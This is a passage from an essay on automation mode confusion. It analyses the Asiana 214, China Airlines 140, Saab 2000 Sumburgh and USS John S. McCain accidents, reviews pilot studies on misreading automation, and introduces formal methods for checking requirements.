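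Pulling the levers back put the autothrottle into HOLD. Like the MD-88's CLAMP mode, HOLD leaves the levers where they are and relies on the autopilot to control speed through pitch. The autopilot was off and the trainee was using pitch to get back to the correct path, so neither pitch nor thrust was keeping the speed up. The mode display changed to HOLD, but neither of the pilots noticed, nor did the observer sitting behind them.

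At 500 feet above the airport, the speed had fallen to the correct 137 knots, but the engines were still at idle and the aircraft was descending at about 1,200 feet per minute instead of 700. Asiana's procedures required the crew to abandon the approach in that condition, but they continued. At about 200 feet they realised that they were low and slow, but they did not try to climb away until they were below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer do so.

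Bramble said the trainee had two mistaken beliefs about the autothrottle. He expected it to resume control of the speed after he had overridden it by hand. He also relied on a feature that pilots call "wake-up", which automatically engages the autothrottle if the speed falls too low. The 777 had this feature, but it was not available in HOLD because the autothrottle was already engaged in that mode. Other Asiana pilots had similar gaps in their knowledge.

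Each pilot's flight director has its own switch. Having both switches off at the same time would also have restored automatic speed control, because the autothrottle would have changed to its speed mode and maintained 137 knots. Asiana pilots had an informal habit of turning both off for a visual approach and then turning the monitoring pilot's back on. The instructor followed it loosely, and the two switches were never off together. The crew had no reason to connect a switch for steering guidance with engine control unless somebody had taught them the link.

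### The dispute over the 777

The NTSB's probable cause included only the crew's errors. The pilots mismanaged the descent, unintentionally switched off automatic speed control, monitored the airspeed inadequately and delayed abandoning the approach. The contributing factors included the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot flight director systems, which Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had described inadequately, making a mode error more likely. The others were poor communication between the pilots, insufficient training in visual approaches, weak supervision by the instructor, and fatigue.

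Before the report appeared, Asiana had acknowledged that the likely cause was the crew's failure to maintain airspeed and abandon the landing, according to NTSB documents reported by KQED. But it argued that the crew had reasonably expected the autothrottle to keep the aircraft flying fast enough, and that Boeing should have designed it to do so after a pilot put it in HOLD. AIN's *Asiana Critical of Boeing 777's Autothrottle Design* (2014) reports that the airline also criticised the system that alerts crews when the autothrottle has stopped controlling speed. After the NTSB announced its findings, Asiana said that it agreed with them and emphasised the shortcomings of Boeing's manuals, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Asiana pilots failed to monitor airspeed and altitude, NTSB says* (2014). The quoted passage omits the NTSB's criticism of Asiana's own training, which was in the same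 sentence as its criticism of the manuals.

Boeing rejected the finding about its aircraft. In a statement reproduced in ABC7 News' *NTSB releases final report on Asiana Airlines crash*, the company said the evidence did not support the finding that the automatic flight system contributed, and pointed to the 777's "extraordinary record of safety". That record shows that crews normally manage the aircraft safely. It is weaker evidence that they understand HOLD, because a pilot who watches the airspeed and adds thrust in time may never discover that the protection was absent.

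Regulators had raised the issue with Boeing before the accident. An FAA test pilot had seen the airspeed fall while the autothrottle was in HOLD and let it keep falling to see what would happen. He too expected the autothrottle to wake up, and he eventually added thrust himself. The European Aviation Safety Agency flew six validation flights on the Boeing 787, a newer airliner, in May 2011. The agency noted in its debriefing document that the rules did not require a wake-up feature, but pilots might regard its absence in some modes as an "inconsistency".

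The test pilot's mistake is strong evidence for the NTSB's finding on complexity, since it cannot be blamed on Asiana's training. But it does not show how much the design mattered on this flight. The crew could read their airspeed throughout, and the idle engines and steep descent at 500 feet were reason enough to abandon the landing. The NTSB attributed their poor monitoring to expectation, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation. The crew expected the autothrottle to prevent a dangerous loss of speed partly because it does so in other modes.

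The NTSB recommended that the FAA require Boeing to improve 777 training on autothrottle modes and automatic engagement, and then require airlines to use the new training. It also wanted simpler automation and a better warning of low speed near the ground. The 777's existing low-speed alert was intended to prevent stalls in cruising flight. The NTSB suggested that an alert for approaches may need to account for the aircraft's height and how long its engines take to respond, as well as its speed.

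## Hidden side effects of commands and conflicts over control

On the Boeing 777 that crashed at San Francisco, turning off two switches for steering guidance would also have restored automatic speed control, which would have helped the crew. In other designs, a command has an unintended side effect, which the operator does not want and has no reason to expect. A related flaw is a badly chosen operator authority limit, a rule in the automation that blocks or weakens an operator's command. Such limits can prevent dangerous errors, but operators may also believe they have taken control when the automation still has part of it. Both flaws contributed to the crash of China Airlines flight 140 in 1994.

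### The go-around lever at Nagoya

On the evening of 26 April 1994, an Airbus A300-600R from Taipei was approaching Nagoya in Japan with 271 people on board. The co-pilot was flying by hand when, at about 1,070 feet, he accidentally triggered the go lever, which pilots use to abandon a landing and climb away (a go-around). A hundred seconds later the aircraft hit the ground beside the runway, and 264 people died.

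The go lever sits just below the thrust lever's knob, and pilots move it in the same direction as they move the thrust lever to reduce power. According to the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996), the official Japanese inquiry, the co-pilot may have mistaken the go lever for the autothrottle disconnect button, or caught it while adjusting the thrust. The commission concluded that the lever's design contributed to the error.

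The autothrottle immediately increased power, and the flight director changed to go-around mode. If a pilot then engaged the autopilot, it would also start in that mode and fly a go-around. The captain saw what had happened and told the co-pilot to "disengage it". The co-pilot reduced the thrust and pushed the control wheel forward to return to the glide path. Thirteen seconds after the lever moved, one pilot engaged both autopilots. The commission could not establish which pilot did this, but thought the crew probably wanted help regaining the glide path. Instead, the autopilots began a go-around.

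Two surfaces at the tail control an A300's pitch. The tailplane is the small horizontal wing at the back, and the elevators are hinged panels along its rear edge. The control wheel moves the elevators. The whole tailplane also tilts slowly to balance the aircraft, so the pilot does not have to keep pushing or pulling on the wheel. Pilots make this adjustment, called trim, with a switch when flying by hand, and the automation makes it when an autopilot is on. The tailplane, including the elevators, has about three times the area of the elevators alone, so tilting it by one degree has a considerably greater effect than moving the elevators by one degree.

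A pilot who pushed hard enough on this aircraft's control wheel could override the autopilot's control of the elevators. But in go-around mode the autopilot remained engaged and kept control of the tailplane, however hard the pilot pushed. The co-pilot was therefore using the elevators to lower the nose while the autopilot was using the tailplane to raise it:

| Seconds after the go lever moved | Event | Elevators (nose-down) | Tailplane (nose-up) |
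|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | A pilot engages both autopilots | 3.5° | 5.3° |
| 32 | Tailplane nears its limit | 8.5° | 12.3° |
| 44 | Co-pilot disconnects the autopilots | 9.9° | 12.3° |
| 58 | Captain takes over the controls | 14.1° | 12.3° |

For a while the two movements roughly cancelled each other out. The aircraft flew level and then began to descend, as the crew wanted, which helped hide the conflict. The co-pilot felt unusually strong resistance in the wheel but did not tell the captain. He seems to have pressed the trim switch three times to relieve it, but that switch does not work while an autopilot is engaged.

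The captain knew which mode the aircraft was in and pointed it out to the co-pilot twice more, but the crew did not manage to leave it. The commission inferred that they had pressed only the button for landing mode, which has no effect during a go-around. To cancel the go-around completely, they had to select another vertical mode and another lateral mode, which the manual did not make clear. The display could also mislead them, because if a pilot changed only the vertical mode, the words "GO AROUND" disappeared from the flight mode annunciator although part of the function was still active.

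When the co-pilot disconnected the autopilots, the tailplane stayed where the autopilots had left it. "Sir, I still cannot push it down," he told the captain. Eight seconds after the disconnection, the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle, and the aircraft's stall protection automatically increased the thrust. With the tailplane almost fully nose-up, the extra thrust raised the nose further. The captain took over and pushed the wheel fully forward. When that did not work, he abandoned the landing and increased the power again. The nose rose to more than 50 degrees above the horizon, and the aircraft stalled and fell from about 1,730 feet.

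The crew had two indications of what the tailplane was doing, a position indicator and a pair of striped wheels that turned as it moved. Both were on the central pedestal, outside the pilots' normal view, and the cockpit was dark. Airbus had originally designed the A300-600 to sound a warning, the "whooler", when the tailplane was moving, whether or not an autopilot was on. During certification, the UK's Civil Aviation Authority asked Airbus to stop the whooler sounding excessively in the last moments of an automatic landing. Airbus responded by disabling it whenever the autopilot was in command. The commission thought that a continuous whooler would have alerted the crew.

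The missing requirement is that if a pilot pushes or pulls the control wheel harder than a set force, the autopilot must disengage, whatever its mode, before it can trim the tailplane against the pilot.

### A modification the airline could postpone

Airbus had already written most of that requirement. In March 1985 an A300-600 had gone badly out of trim while its crew pushed or pulled against the autopilot. Airbus then developed a modification, which the French authorities approved in 1988, that disconnected the autopilot when a pilot applied a force of more than 15 kilograms. The disconnect did not work in go-around mode or in the final phase of an automatic landing. The Nagoya aircraft left the factory with this modification.

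Two more aircraft had the same problem in go-around mode, an A300 at Helsinki in January 1989 and an A310 at Moscow in February 1991. In the Moscow case, according to Gawron, a pilot pushed the nose down during an automatic go-around, and the autopilot trimmed it up. When the autopilot changed to altitude-acquire mode, where the force limit did apply, it disconnected and left the aircraft badly out of trim. The aircraft went through several extreme pitch oscillations before the crew regained control.

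In June 1993 Airbus offered airlines a modification that extended the force limit to go-around mode at heights above 400 feet, classed as "Recommended", not "Mandatory". China Airlines judged that it was not urgent and decided to modify its flight control computers when they next needed repair, but none did before the crash ten months later. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission concluded that the modification would have disconnected the autopilots and kept the aircraft out of its dangerous state. It criticised Airbus for not giving the change the highest priority and the French authorities for not promptly making it compulsory. After the crash, Taiwan's authorities ordered the airline to make the change, which took about four months.

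France's accident investigators, the BEA, disputed much of this in comments that the commission printed with its report. They argued that every pilot learns to disconnect automation that behaves unexpectedly and to relieve a heavy force on the wheel by trimming. The manual had contained a caution about overriding the autopilot since 1991, and the co-pilot had practised the situation in a simulator in 1992. At Helsinki, the crew had recovered by using the manual trim wheel, which both disconnects the autopilot and corrects the tailplane. The investigators of the Helsinki and Moscow incidents had found operational causes and had not recommended changing the autopilot. The BEA also opposed adding another alarm, arguing that too many alarms make flying less safe.

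The BEA is right that the crew could have solved the problem by using the trim wheel in time. But the captain was less prepared than the co-pilot. His list of simulator exercises did not include overriding the autopilot, and French and Taiwanese officials said that the simulator he used did not reproduce the effect in go-around mode. The manual was also confusing. It presented overriding as a protection against a faulty autopilot and prohibited it when the autopilot was working normally, but did not explain how a pilot could tell the difference.

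The advice to disconnect also depends on knowing that the autopilot is on. The BEA itself thought the captain probably did not know, because two seconds after somebody engaged the autopilots he told the co-pilot to watch outside. The commission considered this possible, but also suggested that he believed the go-around mode was off, or that his experience on the Boeing 747 led him to expect he could overpower the autopilots. Training managers interviewed by Woods and Sarter said that "the most important thing to learn is when to click it off". At Nagoya the tailplane took only about 19 seconds to reach its extreme position, and switching the autopilots off after that did not bring it back.

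The two sides agreed more on the remedy than on the blame. In June 1994 the BEA recommended studying changes that would make the autopilot disconnect when a pilot overrode it in landing or go-around mode, and wanted the resulting modifications to be compulsory. That August the French authorities ordered airlines to make the 1993 modification within 24 months. The FAA gave American operators 60 days. The American NTSB recommended that a specified force should disconnect the autopilot at any altitude and in any mode, and asked for a clear alert when the tailplane moved.

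### The Saab 2000 near Sumburgh

Twenty years later, the crew of a much smaller airliner with a different autopilot faced a similar situation. Lightning struck a Saab 2000 at 2,000 feet on 15 December 2014 as it flew from Aberdeen to Sumburgh in Shetland with 33 people on board, according to The Press and Journal. The captain believed the strike had disconnected the autopilot and that he was flying the aircraft himself.

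The autopilot was still on, and as the pilots pulled the nose up, it trimmed the nose down to return to the selected altitude (UK Air Accidents Investigation Branch, *Air Accident Report*, 2016). The aircraft climbed to 4,000 feet and then pitched to 19 degrees nose-down. It exceeded its maximum operating speed by 80 knots and descended at up to 9,500 feet per minute. It began to climb again 1,100 feet above the sea, a height it would have lost in about seven seconds at its peak rate of descent.

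The captain had reasons for his belief. Flight Safety Australia reports that he had flown 4,640 hours on the earlier Saab 340 but only 143 on the Saab 2000. His training on the 340 had included an exercise in which a lightning strike disconnected the autopilot. When a pilot overrides the autopilot on either type, a small letter appears on the main flight display to warn of a trim problem, but the captain did not remember seeing it.

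The investigators compared 22 types of airliner. *AAIB*, an article about the investigation by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, lists three features that only the Saab 2000 combined. Pilots could move the elevators by force without disengaging the autopilot, the autopilot could trim in the opposite direction to their input, and the main trim switches did not disengage it. As a result, neither of a pilot's usual ways of controlling pitch disengaged the autopilot, and the pilot could still feel some response from the aircraft.

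The remedy would be a requirement that the autopilot disengage whenever the pilot applies a sustained pull or push to the control column or uses the main trim switches at all.

In February 2015 Saab sent operators a newsletter explaining that manual inputs do not disengage the autopilot and that the main trim switches do not work while it is on. This information is useful, but the captain still would not have known from it that his autopilot was on. The AAIB made five recommendations on the design of the autopilot and the certification of such systems. The first was for the European Aviation Safety Agency to review the Saab 2000's autopilot.

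Sweden's accident investigation authority objected that modifying a whole fleet of certified aircraft is a very invasive measure, which investigators should recommend only when it is proportionate to a particularly serious risk (SHK 2016). It noted that the airline had already improved crew information and training. Proportionality is a fair test, since one dangerous flight is little evidence of how often the problem would recur. But the comparison with other airliners shows that other manufacturers had avoided this combination of features, which weakens the case for leaving the design alone.

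### Protection against accidental disconnection

Designers have good reason to make an autopilot resist some manual inputs, because if the slightest pressure on the controls could switch it off, a pilot might do so by accident and not notice. Something similar happened to an Eastern Air Lines L-1011 near Miami in December 1972. The crew were preoccupied with an apparent landing gear fault when, according to Gawron, a light force on the control wheel disengaged the altitude hold. They did not hear the altitude alert, and the aircraft crashed.

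Airbus gave a different reason for the A300's override, describing it as a safety device that let a crew regain control if the autopilot malfunctioned. The pilot could overpower the autopilot and move the elevators at once, and the autopilot would resume control as soon as he let go. This makes sense for a brief fault, but the tailplane can move a long way during a long override.

The usual compromise is to disconnect the autopilot when the force on the controls exceeds a threshold. A limit of 15 kilograms is high enough that an accidental bump is unlikely to reach it, but low enough for a pilot who is struggling with the aircraft. A sound when the autopilot disconnects, which the A300 had, alerts the crew if somebody crosses the threshold by accident. The threshold also has to apply early. In Moscow it took effect only after the mode changed, and the crew suddenly received an aircraft that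 was badly out of trim.

Airbus did not extend the new limit to go-arounds below 400 feet, where an accidental disconnection would leave the pilot little time to react. But the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission pointed out that a pilot who held the nose down during a go-around from a very low height could still cause the autopilot to trim the nose up. The BEA wrote that a further directive for heights below 400 feet would follow. Regulators later wrote general rules on overriding autopilots.

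Designers can also remove the conflict while keeping the autopilot engaged, by preventing the autopilot from trimming against the pilot. A pilot could then lean on the wheel by accident without disconnecting the autopilot, or push on purpose without putting the aircraft out of trim. Pilots could still mistakenly think they are flying by hand, so this design would still need a clear display showing that the autopilot is engaged.

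### The steering of the USS John S. McCain

The crews at Nagoya and Sumburgh shared control with an autopilot, but on a ship's bridge several people share control with one another through consoles, and a command at one console can change what another one does. The NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* (2019) describes how, on 21 August 2017, the crew of the John S. McCain thought they had lost steering while overtaking the Alnic MC in a shipping lane in the Singapore Strait. The ships collided about three minutes later, according to GlobalSpec. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured.

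According to the NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight*, the crew was moving control of the engines' thrust between consoles when a sailor unintentionally moved control of the steering too, from the helm to another station called the lee helm. The helmsman could no longer steer and reported a failure. There was no failure, and the ship could still be steered from the lee helm. The accidental transfer was possible because the steering system was in backup manual mode, which removed a safeguard against it.

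A second misunderstanding concerned the engines. The lee helmsman reduced only the port throttle, so the starboard side pushed harder and the ship turned faster to port, towards the tanker. Nobody on the bridge was checking how he carried out his orders, so nobody noticed the mismatch, according to NTSB findings reprinted by PassageMaker. While the crew were trying to regain control of the steering, the rudders were briefly and accidentally turned to port from a steering position at the stern, which delayed the turn away from the tanker.

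The first misunderstanding would not have occurred if the system had required the helmsman who had steering to release it before another console could take over, in backup manual mode as in every other mode. An absolute rule could cause problems in an emergency, when a sailor may need to take over from a console that has failed or a helmsman who cannot respond, and a backup mode is the natural place to allow this. A deliberate emergency takeover, announced loudly at both stations, would meet that need without allowing a silent transfer during routine work.

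The designers evidently foresaw accidental transfers, since they built a safeguard against them. But the safeguard was unavailable in one mode, much as the 777's automatic low-speed protection was unavailable in HOLD. The crew were poorly placed to compensate. The Washington Examiner's *'30 seconds'* reports that they were unfamiliar with the steering system and that several of them were severely fatigued.

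According to Professional Mariner, the NTSB found that the probable cause was the Navy's "lack of effective operational oversight", which resulted in insufficient training and inadequate bridge procedures. Contributing factors included the bridge team's loss of situational awareness and its failure to follow the emergency procedure for lost steering, which required the crew to warn nearby ships. The console's design made the accidental transfer possible, but better training could have helped the crew find the steering within those three minutes, and a radio warning might have given the tanker more time.

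The NTSB made seven recommendations to the Navy, including permanent guidance for destroyers with the same type of integrated bridge system, according to Maritime Professional's *NTSB Weighs in on McCain Collision*. The Naval Safety Command's summary of lessons from the accident, *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision*, lists failures the investigation found, including the procedures for transferring steering and thrust and the decision to transfer thrust control in a congested waterway. Repairs kept the ship out of operations until June 2020.

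## How often trained operators misread automation, and whose error it is

Accident reports cannot show how often trained operators misread automation on ordinary days, because investigators study events that ended badly, such as the John S. McCain collision. To find out, researchers have surveyed airline pilots, tested them in simulators and tracked their eye movements. Much of what they found supports the argument that these errors begin in the requirements, but some of it is good evidence against it.

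### What experienced pilots did not know

Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots who flew the Boeing 737-300 for one airline, and 135 replied. The respondents had flown the type for 944 hours on average, yet 45 per cent agreed that its flight management system still had modes and features they did not understand. The figure was 11 per cent among pilots with previous glass-cockpit experience and 54 per cent among those without, although the experienced group had only 19 members.

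The largest group of surprises the pilots reported involved vertical navigation, in which the flight management computer calculates a climb or descent path and flies it. One crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but air traffic control told them to level off at 29,000 and they did not change the cruise altitude in the computer. When they reached the point where the descent should have begun, the aircraft stayed level and its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots. Once the crew started the descent themselves, the computer flew the aircraft down at 6,000 feet per minute to get back to its path.

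Another 28 reports concerned mode changes the pilots had not commanded, and 54 concerned data the computer rejected. The airline was using three slightly different versions of the software at the time, which required different formats for the same entry. When the format was wrong, the computer displayed "Invalid Entry", which did not help pilots find the right one. Some of these rejections contributed to aircraft straying from their assigned altitudes.

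Only 15 per cent of the pilots answered the questionnaire, and those with an incident to report may have been more likely to reply. Sarter and Woods therefore also ran a test that put every pilot in the same situations. They recruited 20 pilots, 14 of whom had flown glass-cockpit aircraft for about 1,000 hours on average, and the other six were finishing their training on the 737-300. Each flew an hour-long simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco with an instructor as the second pilot. An observer introduced failures, and the pilots answered questions during quiet moments.

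Fewer than six pilots had difficulty with any of the routine tasks, such as changing the route or entering a holding pattern. Most of them struggled with several less familiar ones:

| Task or question | Result among the 20 pilots |
|---|---|
| Explain how to abort a take-off at 40 knots | 16 omitted a necessary step |
| Name the two main mode indications expected during take-off | 5 named both |
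| Give the height at which go-around mode becomes available | 5 knew it |
| Explain how to leave approach mode during the final descent | 3 knew all three ways, 7 knew none |

The missing step in the aborted take-off was disconnecting the autothrottle. Until the aircraft reaches 64 knots, the autothrottle drives the levers towards take-off thrust, so if a pilot only pulls them back at 40 knots, they will move forward again. When the researchers asked directly about disconnecting it, three of the 16 realised what they had left out, and two said they would hold the levers back by hand. One of the four who gave the right procedure could not explain the reason for it.

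The observer also made the glide path signal fail at about 3,000 feet. The glide path indication and the flight director's steering bars disappeared from the main display, and the only warning flag appeared on a standby instrument. As with the missing "ALT" in Palmer's altitude bust, the most prominent sign was that something was missing. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking directly at the display.

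One participant said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Sarter and Woods suspected that many pilots overestimate their knowledge, because they can avoid the parts of the system they do not understand. The results of a questionnaire that Mauro and colleagues gave to airline pilots are consistent with this. Although only eight pilots rated their knowledge of automation as small or very small, 61 per cent of those asked why an aircraft had missed its altitude restrictions during a programmed descent gave no acceptable explanation, and 42 per cent gave none for an altitude capture that failed to level the aircraft off.

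These percentages are not error rates for real flights. Sarter and Woods chose their tasks partly because pilots had already reported trouble with them, and describing an aborted take-off is different from carrying one out. But the results show that qualified pilots can fly a routine trip competently while holding wrong beliefs about the automation, which routine flying gives them little chance to discover.

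### Where pilots look

Pilots could compensate for some of these gaps by watching the flight mode annunciator. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) described an experiment by Boeing, NASA and the University of Illinois that tested whether they do. Twenty Boeing 747-400 pilots from two American airlines, half captains and half first officers, flew from San Francisco to Los Angeles in a simulator that recorded what they looked at. Three times, the experimenters artificially changed a mode name on the annunciator to see whether the pilot would notice.

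An eye-tracking study published in 2007 found that pilots watched basic flight parameters much more than the indications of what the automation was doing. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected was active or to notice a change that the automation had made. In other cases they looked at the new mode name without working out what it meant for the aircraft. Crews in another eye-tracking experiment also relied little on the mode annunciator and kept track of the autopilot in various other ways.

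Eye movements are an imperfect guide to what a pilot knows. Mumaw and Billman point out in *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* that a person can look at an indication without understanding it, and can know something without having looked at the indication for it. For example, a pilot who sees the altimeter stop moving may correctly infer that the autopilot is holding altitude. The finding that pilots looked and still did not understand is therefore more informative than a count of glances. It means that telling pilots to watch the annunciator more closely would remove only some of the errors.

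It is also reasonable for pilots to prioritize speed and altitude, since those keep the aircraft safe, but as a result they often discover a wrong mode late.

### Surprises in airline service

The best estimate of how often this happens comes from *Automation surprise* (de Boer and Hurts, 2017), a survey of 200 Dutch airline pilots. It asked about the last time they had wondered something like "What is it doing now?" The pilots reported about three such surprises a year each. Fewer than 10 per cent of the events put the aircraft into an undesired state, and only one damaged it. Surprises were more common among less experienced pilots, in more complex modes and during duty periods longer than eight hours.

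The median pilot in the sample flew 28 flights a month, so three surprises a year is roughly one for every 110 flights. An undesired state would occur on fewer than one flight in a thousand. Avi-Go's news item *Automation Surprise* reports a similar figure from a survey by Joris Field, in which 145 airline pilots averaged two mode confusions a year. Vertical navigation caused the most. The item is a secondhand summary, but its somewhat lower figure is plausible because mode confusion is only one kind of automation surprise.

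Both surveys depend on pilots' memory and willingness to volunteer. They also leave out every case in which the crew never realised that they had misread the automation, for example because the aircraft happened to do what they wanted while in the wrong mode. The estimate of three a year is therefore closer to a count of the misreadings that pilots noticed than of all misreadings.

### Whether the errors follow the design

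These errors depend heavily on what the automation was doing, whereas they should depend mainly on who was flying if carelessness caused most of them. Pilots on one airline's 737s, Field's respondents and the pilots questioned by Mauro and colleagues all had particular trouble with vertical navigation. Different researchers collected these results with different methods, so a quirk of one airline or one questionnaire is unlikely to explain them.

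Reports alone could mislead because they don't show how often pilots use each function. Pilots may mention vertical navigation most often because they use it constantly, or because they use it during busy descents. Mauro and colleagues avoided this problem by giving every pilot in a group the same events. Just 21 per cent gave only acceptable explanations of the failed descent, far fewer than for the overshot radio beam. Pilots did worst when the automation's behaviour depended on calculations they could not see.

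Mauro and colleagues argue that the automation has to be complex because it flies in a complex environment with little help from the crew, and they do not conclude that designers should simplify it. A descent through busy airspace with several speed and altitude restrictions would indeed be difficult under any design. A cluster of errors shows where the difficulty lies, but it takes further evidence to show whether a better design could have reduced it. A better design clearly could have reduced some of the errors, since nothing about the airspace required one airline's computers to accept the same altitude restriction in different formats.

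### Crews usually recover

The Dutch figures are also the best argument for leaving the designs as they are. *Models of Automation Surprise* (De Boer and Dekker, 2017), which analysed the same survey, reports that pilots noticed 89 per cent of the surprises themselves. An alerting system detected 7 per cent and the other pilot 5 per cent. If crews catch nearly all surprises and almost none cause harm, a manufacturer could reasonably spend its safety budget on something else.

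But the 89 per cent covers only surprises that somebody noticed, so it doesn't measure how many went unnoticed. Recovery also depends on the conditions. Woods and Sarter describe how the need to monitor, communicate and find information grows as a situation becomes more unusual or moves faster, so the automation needs the most attention when the crew have the least to spare. Other crews safely handled the autothrottle fault of flight 1951 in easier conditions.

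The argument from recovery does limit what the thesis can claim about danger. A requirement that briefly puzzles pilots at cruising altitude is still poor, but it may not justify changing a certified aircraft.

### Monitoring as part of the job

Many pilots and investigators would say that the crew's job is to monitor the automation, so a crew who fail to read a working display have made an error whatever the designers did. On this view, the crew at San Francisco who missed the idle engines and falling airspeed are an obvious example.

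In *Ironies of Automation*, Strauch, who is retired from the NTSB, questions how much anyone can expect of a person monitoring automation. The paper pays tribute to a 1983 paper of the same name by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who noted that people's visual monitoring deteriorates after about half an hour. Bainbridge also pointed out that engineers install automatic control because it works better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working. She called this an "impossible task", since if the computer makes decisions because human judgement is inadequate, the person has no sound basis for deciding which of them to accept.

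Her argument fits the officers of the Royal Majesty, who watched an apparently reliable system for more than a day, better than it fits an airline crew in the last minutes of an approach. Tired attention cannot explain a failure to read the airspeed over two minutes. It is more relevant that a pilot needs some idea of what should happen next to monitor well. A pilot who does not expect the autothrottle to stop controlling speed has no particular reason to look for the word HOLD, and may not understand its importance after seeing it.

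Regulators have asked crews to monitor better, but Jarvis (2017) notes in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit* that most studies have examined the pilot who is flying. Very few have examined the pilot assigned to monitor, or how the two work together. Without more of this research, it is hard to judge fairly whether a crew that missed an indication did worse than most crews would have.

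### What training can repair

The most difficult objection to the thesis is that training reduces these errors, and the studies contain clear signs that experience and instruction do help. In Sarter and Woods's experiment, all six trainees failed to explain what the automation does if a pilot selects too steep a climb in vertical speed mode, compared with five of the 14 experienced pilots. Five of the trainees, but only two of the experienced pilots, entered a new target at least once and forgot to engage the mode that would use it.

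Some gaps in understanding persisted among experienced pilots. Five of the 14 experienced pilots engaged approach mode without first selecting a lower altitude, and were surprised when the aircraft did not descend. At least ten of the 16 pilots who omitted a step from the aborted take-off must also have been experienced, since most of the pilots in the experiment were. Mauro and colleagues found that the source of a pilot's automation training predicted who could explain their five events no better than flying experience did. They concluded that training should change to teach, for each mode, what it controls, which data it uses, what its target is and what it does when it reaches or misses that target.

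Boeing wanted something similar. Mumaw acknowledged in 2000 that training for pilots new to an aircraft covered only the basics of its automation and left them to learn the rest in service, where weak feedback made learning difficult. Boeing planned to give airlines material explaining why each mode exists and when to use it. It also thought new displays were important but expected them to take longer. Starting with training makes sense for aircraft already in service, because airlines can change their lessons sooner than a manufacturer can update a whole fleet.

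Training has limits. One training manager told Woods and Sarter, "They're building a system that takes more time than we have for training people." Woods and Sarter add that when airlines find a better way to teach, competition pushes them to shorten the course instead of teaching more in the same time. In 2013 the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a partnership of government and industry, concluded that training could improve, but said of errors with flight management systems that "it has not been possible to mitigate them completely through training". De Boer and Dekker cite that finding to support a broader approach.

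### Telling one failure from another

Critics can also say that the thesis could explain any surprise, because an analyst can always think of a warning that would have prevented it and call its absence a requirements failure. De Boer and Dekker's survey, which they used to compare two explanations of automation surprise, illustrates the risk. In one explanation, pilots become complacent, trusting the automation too much and no longer checking it. In the other, pilots interpret events through their current understanding until something no longer fits.

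De Boer and Dekker concluded that the answers supported the second explanation, partly because pilots blamed a lack of knowledge more often than overtrust. But the most common answer, given for 63 per cent of events, was that the system had malfunctioned. De Boer and Dekker reasoned that real malfunctions are rare in certified aircraft, so they counted these answers as misunderstandings by the pilots. That may be right, but the researchers did not check the individual events, so they counted answers that could have been evidence against their view as support for it.

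The comparison between overtrust and lack of knowledge is also uncertain. Pilots named overtrust 38 times, which De Boer and Dekker report as 12 per cent of the 315 reasons given. As a share of the 180 events, the measure they use for malfunctions, it is 21 per cent. They report 19 per cent for lack of knowledge, and if that is also a share of events, pilots named overtrust slightly more often.

"Complacency" is also a circular explanation when an investigator infers it only from the fact that a crew missed something. Either diagnosis needs a testable prediction. One way to get one is to recreate the moment before a surprise in a simulator, with the displays and workload the crew had, and ask other qualified pilots what the automation will do next. If most of them answer correctly, the original crew probably erred in monitoring or discipline.

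If most pilots predict the automation's behaviour wrongly, the researchers should teach a second group the rule the first group lacked and repeat the test. If the second group predicts correctly, that suggests a training failure. If pilots who know the rule still cannot predict the behaviour, because the display omits a necessary fact or shows it too briefly, the requirements are at fault.

The aborted take-off on the 737-300 may well have been a training failure, because the rule is short and the annunciator shows whether the autothrottle has registered a speed above or below 64 knots. Training could not have given the captain in Palmer's simulator time to react, however. Responsibility may also differ between moments of the same accident. Asiana's pilots, for example, could have learned that HOLD disabled the automatic protection, but the airspeed they failed to act on was visible throughout.

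Because a pilot can learn almost any single exception, the second group should learn all the exceptions the aircraft contains, in the time an airline actually allows, and take the test some months later. If pilots fail under those conditions, the design has a requirements problem even if each of its rules is teachable. Studies so far have mostly measured what pilots know and notice with their existing training and displays, so they cannot separate errors caused by the design from errors caused by the training. A trial that varied the display and the training separately could. If pilots made as many errors as before with a redesigned display, but better teaching removed those errors, the thesis would be wrong about that feature.

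## Checking requirements for features that cause mode confusion

A trial that varied the display and the training would need pilots, a simulator and a finished design. By the time a design is finished, the manufacturer has usually settled the automation's logic, and changing it is expensive. Some researchers have therefore looked for features that cause mode confusion earlier, in the written requirements. Since the late 1990s they have used formal methods, which describe a system in mathematical logic so that a computer can examine every behaviour the description allows.

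One approach assumes that some design features mislead operators more than others. Analysts identify these features from past incidents and from studies of pilots, such as Sarter and Woods's, then look for them in a new specification. They can do this before the system is built, but they still need pilots to judge the results.

### Six features to look for

Leveson's group published a list of six such features in 1997, which Miller and Potts (1999), in *Detecting Mode Confusion Through Formal Modeling and Analysis*, adopted for their own work. Each one gives the analyst a question to ask:

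| Feature | What it means | Question to ask of the specification |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous interface | An input or a displayed value means different things in different modes | Does the effect of this input, or the meaning of this output, depend on the mode? |
| Inconsistent behaviour | Similar tasks need different actions, or a function works in most modes but not all | Does the same action have the same kind of effect in every mode? |
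| Indirect mode change | The automation changes mode without an explicit command | Can the mode change when the operator has done nothing? |
| Operator authority limit | The automation blocks, weakens or ignores a command | When does this command have no effect, and how would the operator know? |
| Unintended side effect | A command does something beyond its purpose | What else changes when the operator gives this command? |
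| Lack of feedback | The displays do not show what the automation is doing or will do next | Can two different modes produce the same display? |

One design can have several of these features. At Nagoya, for example, the autopilot limited the co-pilot's control of the tailplane, and little in the cockpit indicated this to him.

Engineers often write requirements in ordinary English, which a computer cannot reliably search for features that cause mode confusion. An analyst therefore rewrites the requirements as a state machine, which describes a system as a finite set of states and the events that move it from one to another. For an autopilot, a state might record which modes are active and which are armed. The events would include a pilot pressing a button and the aircraft approaching its target altitude.

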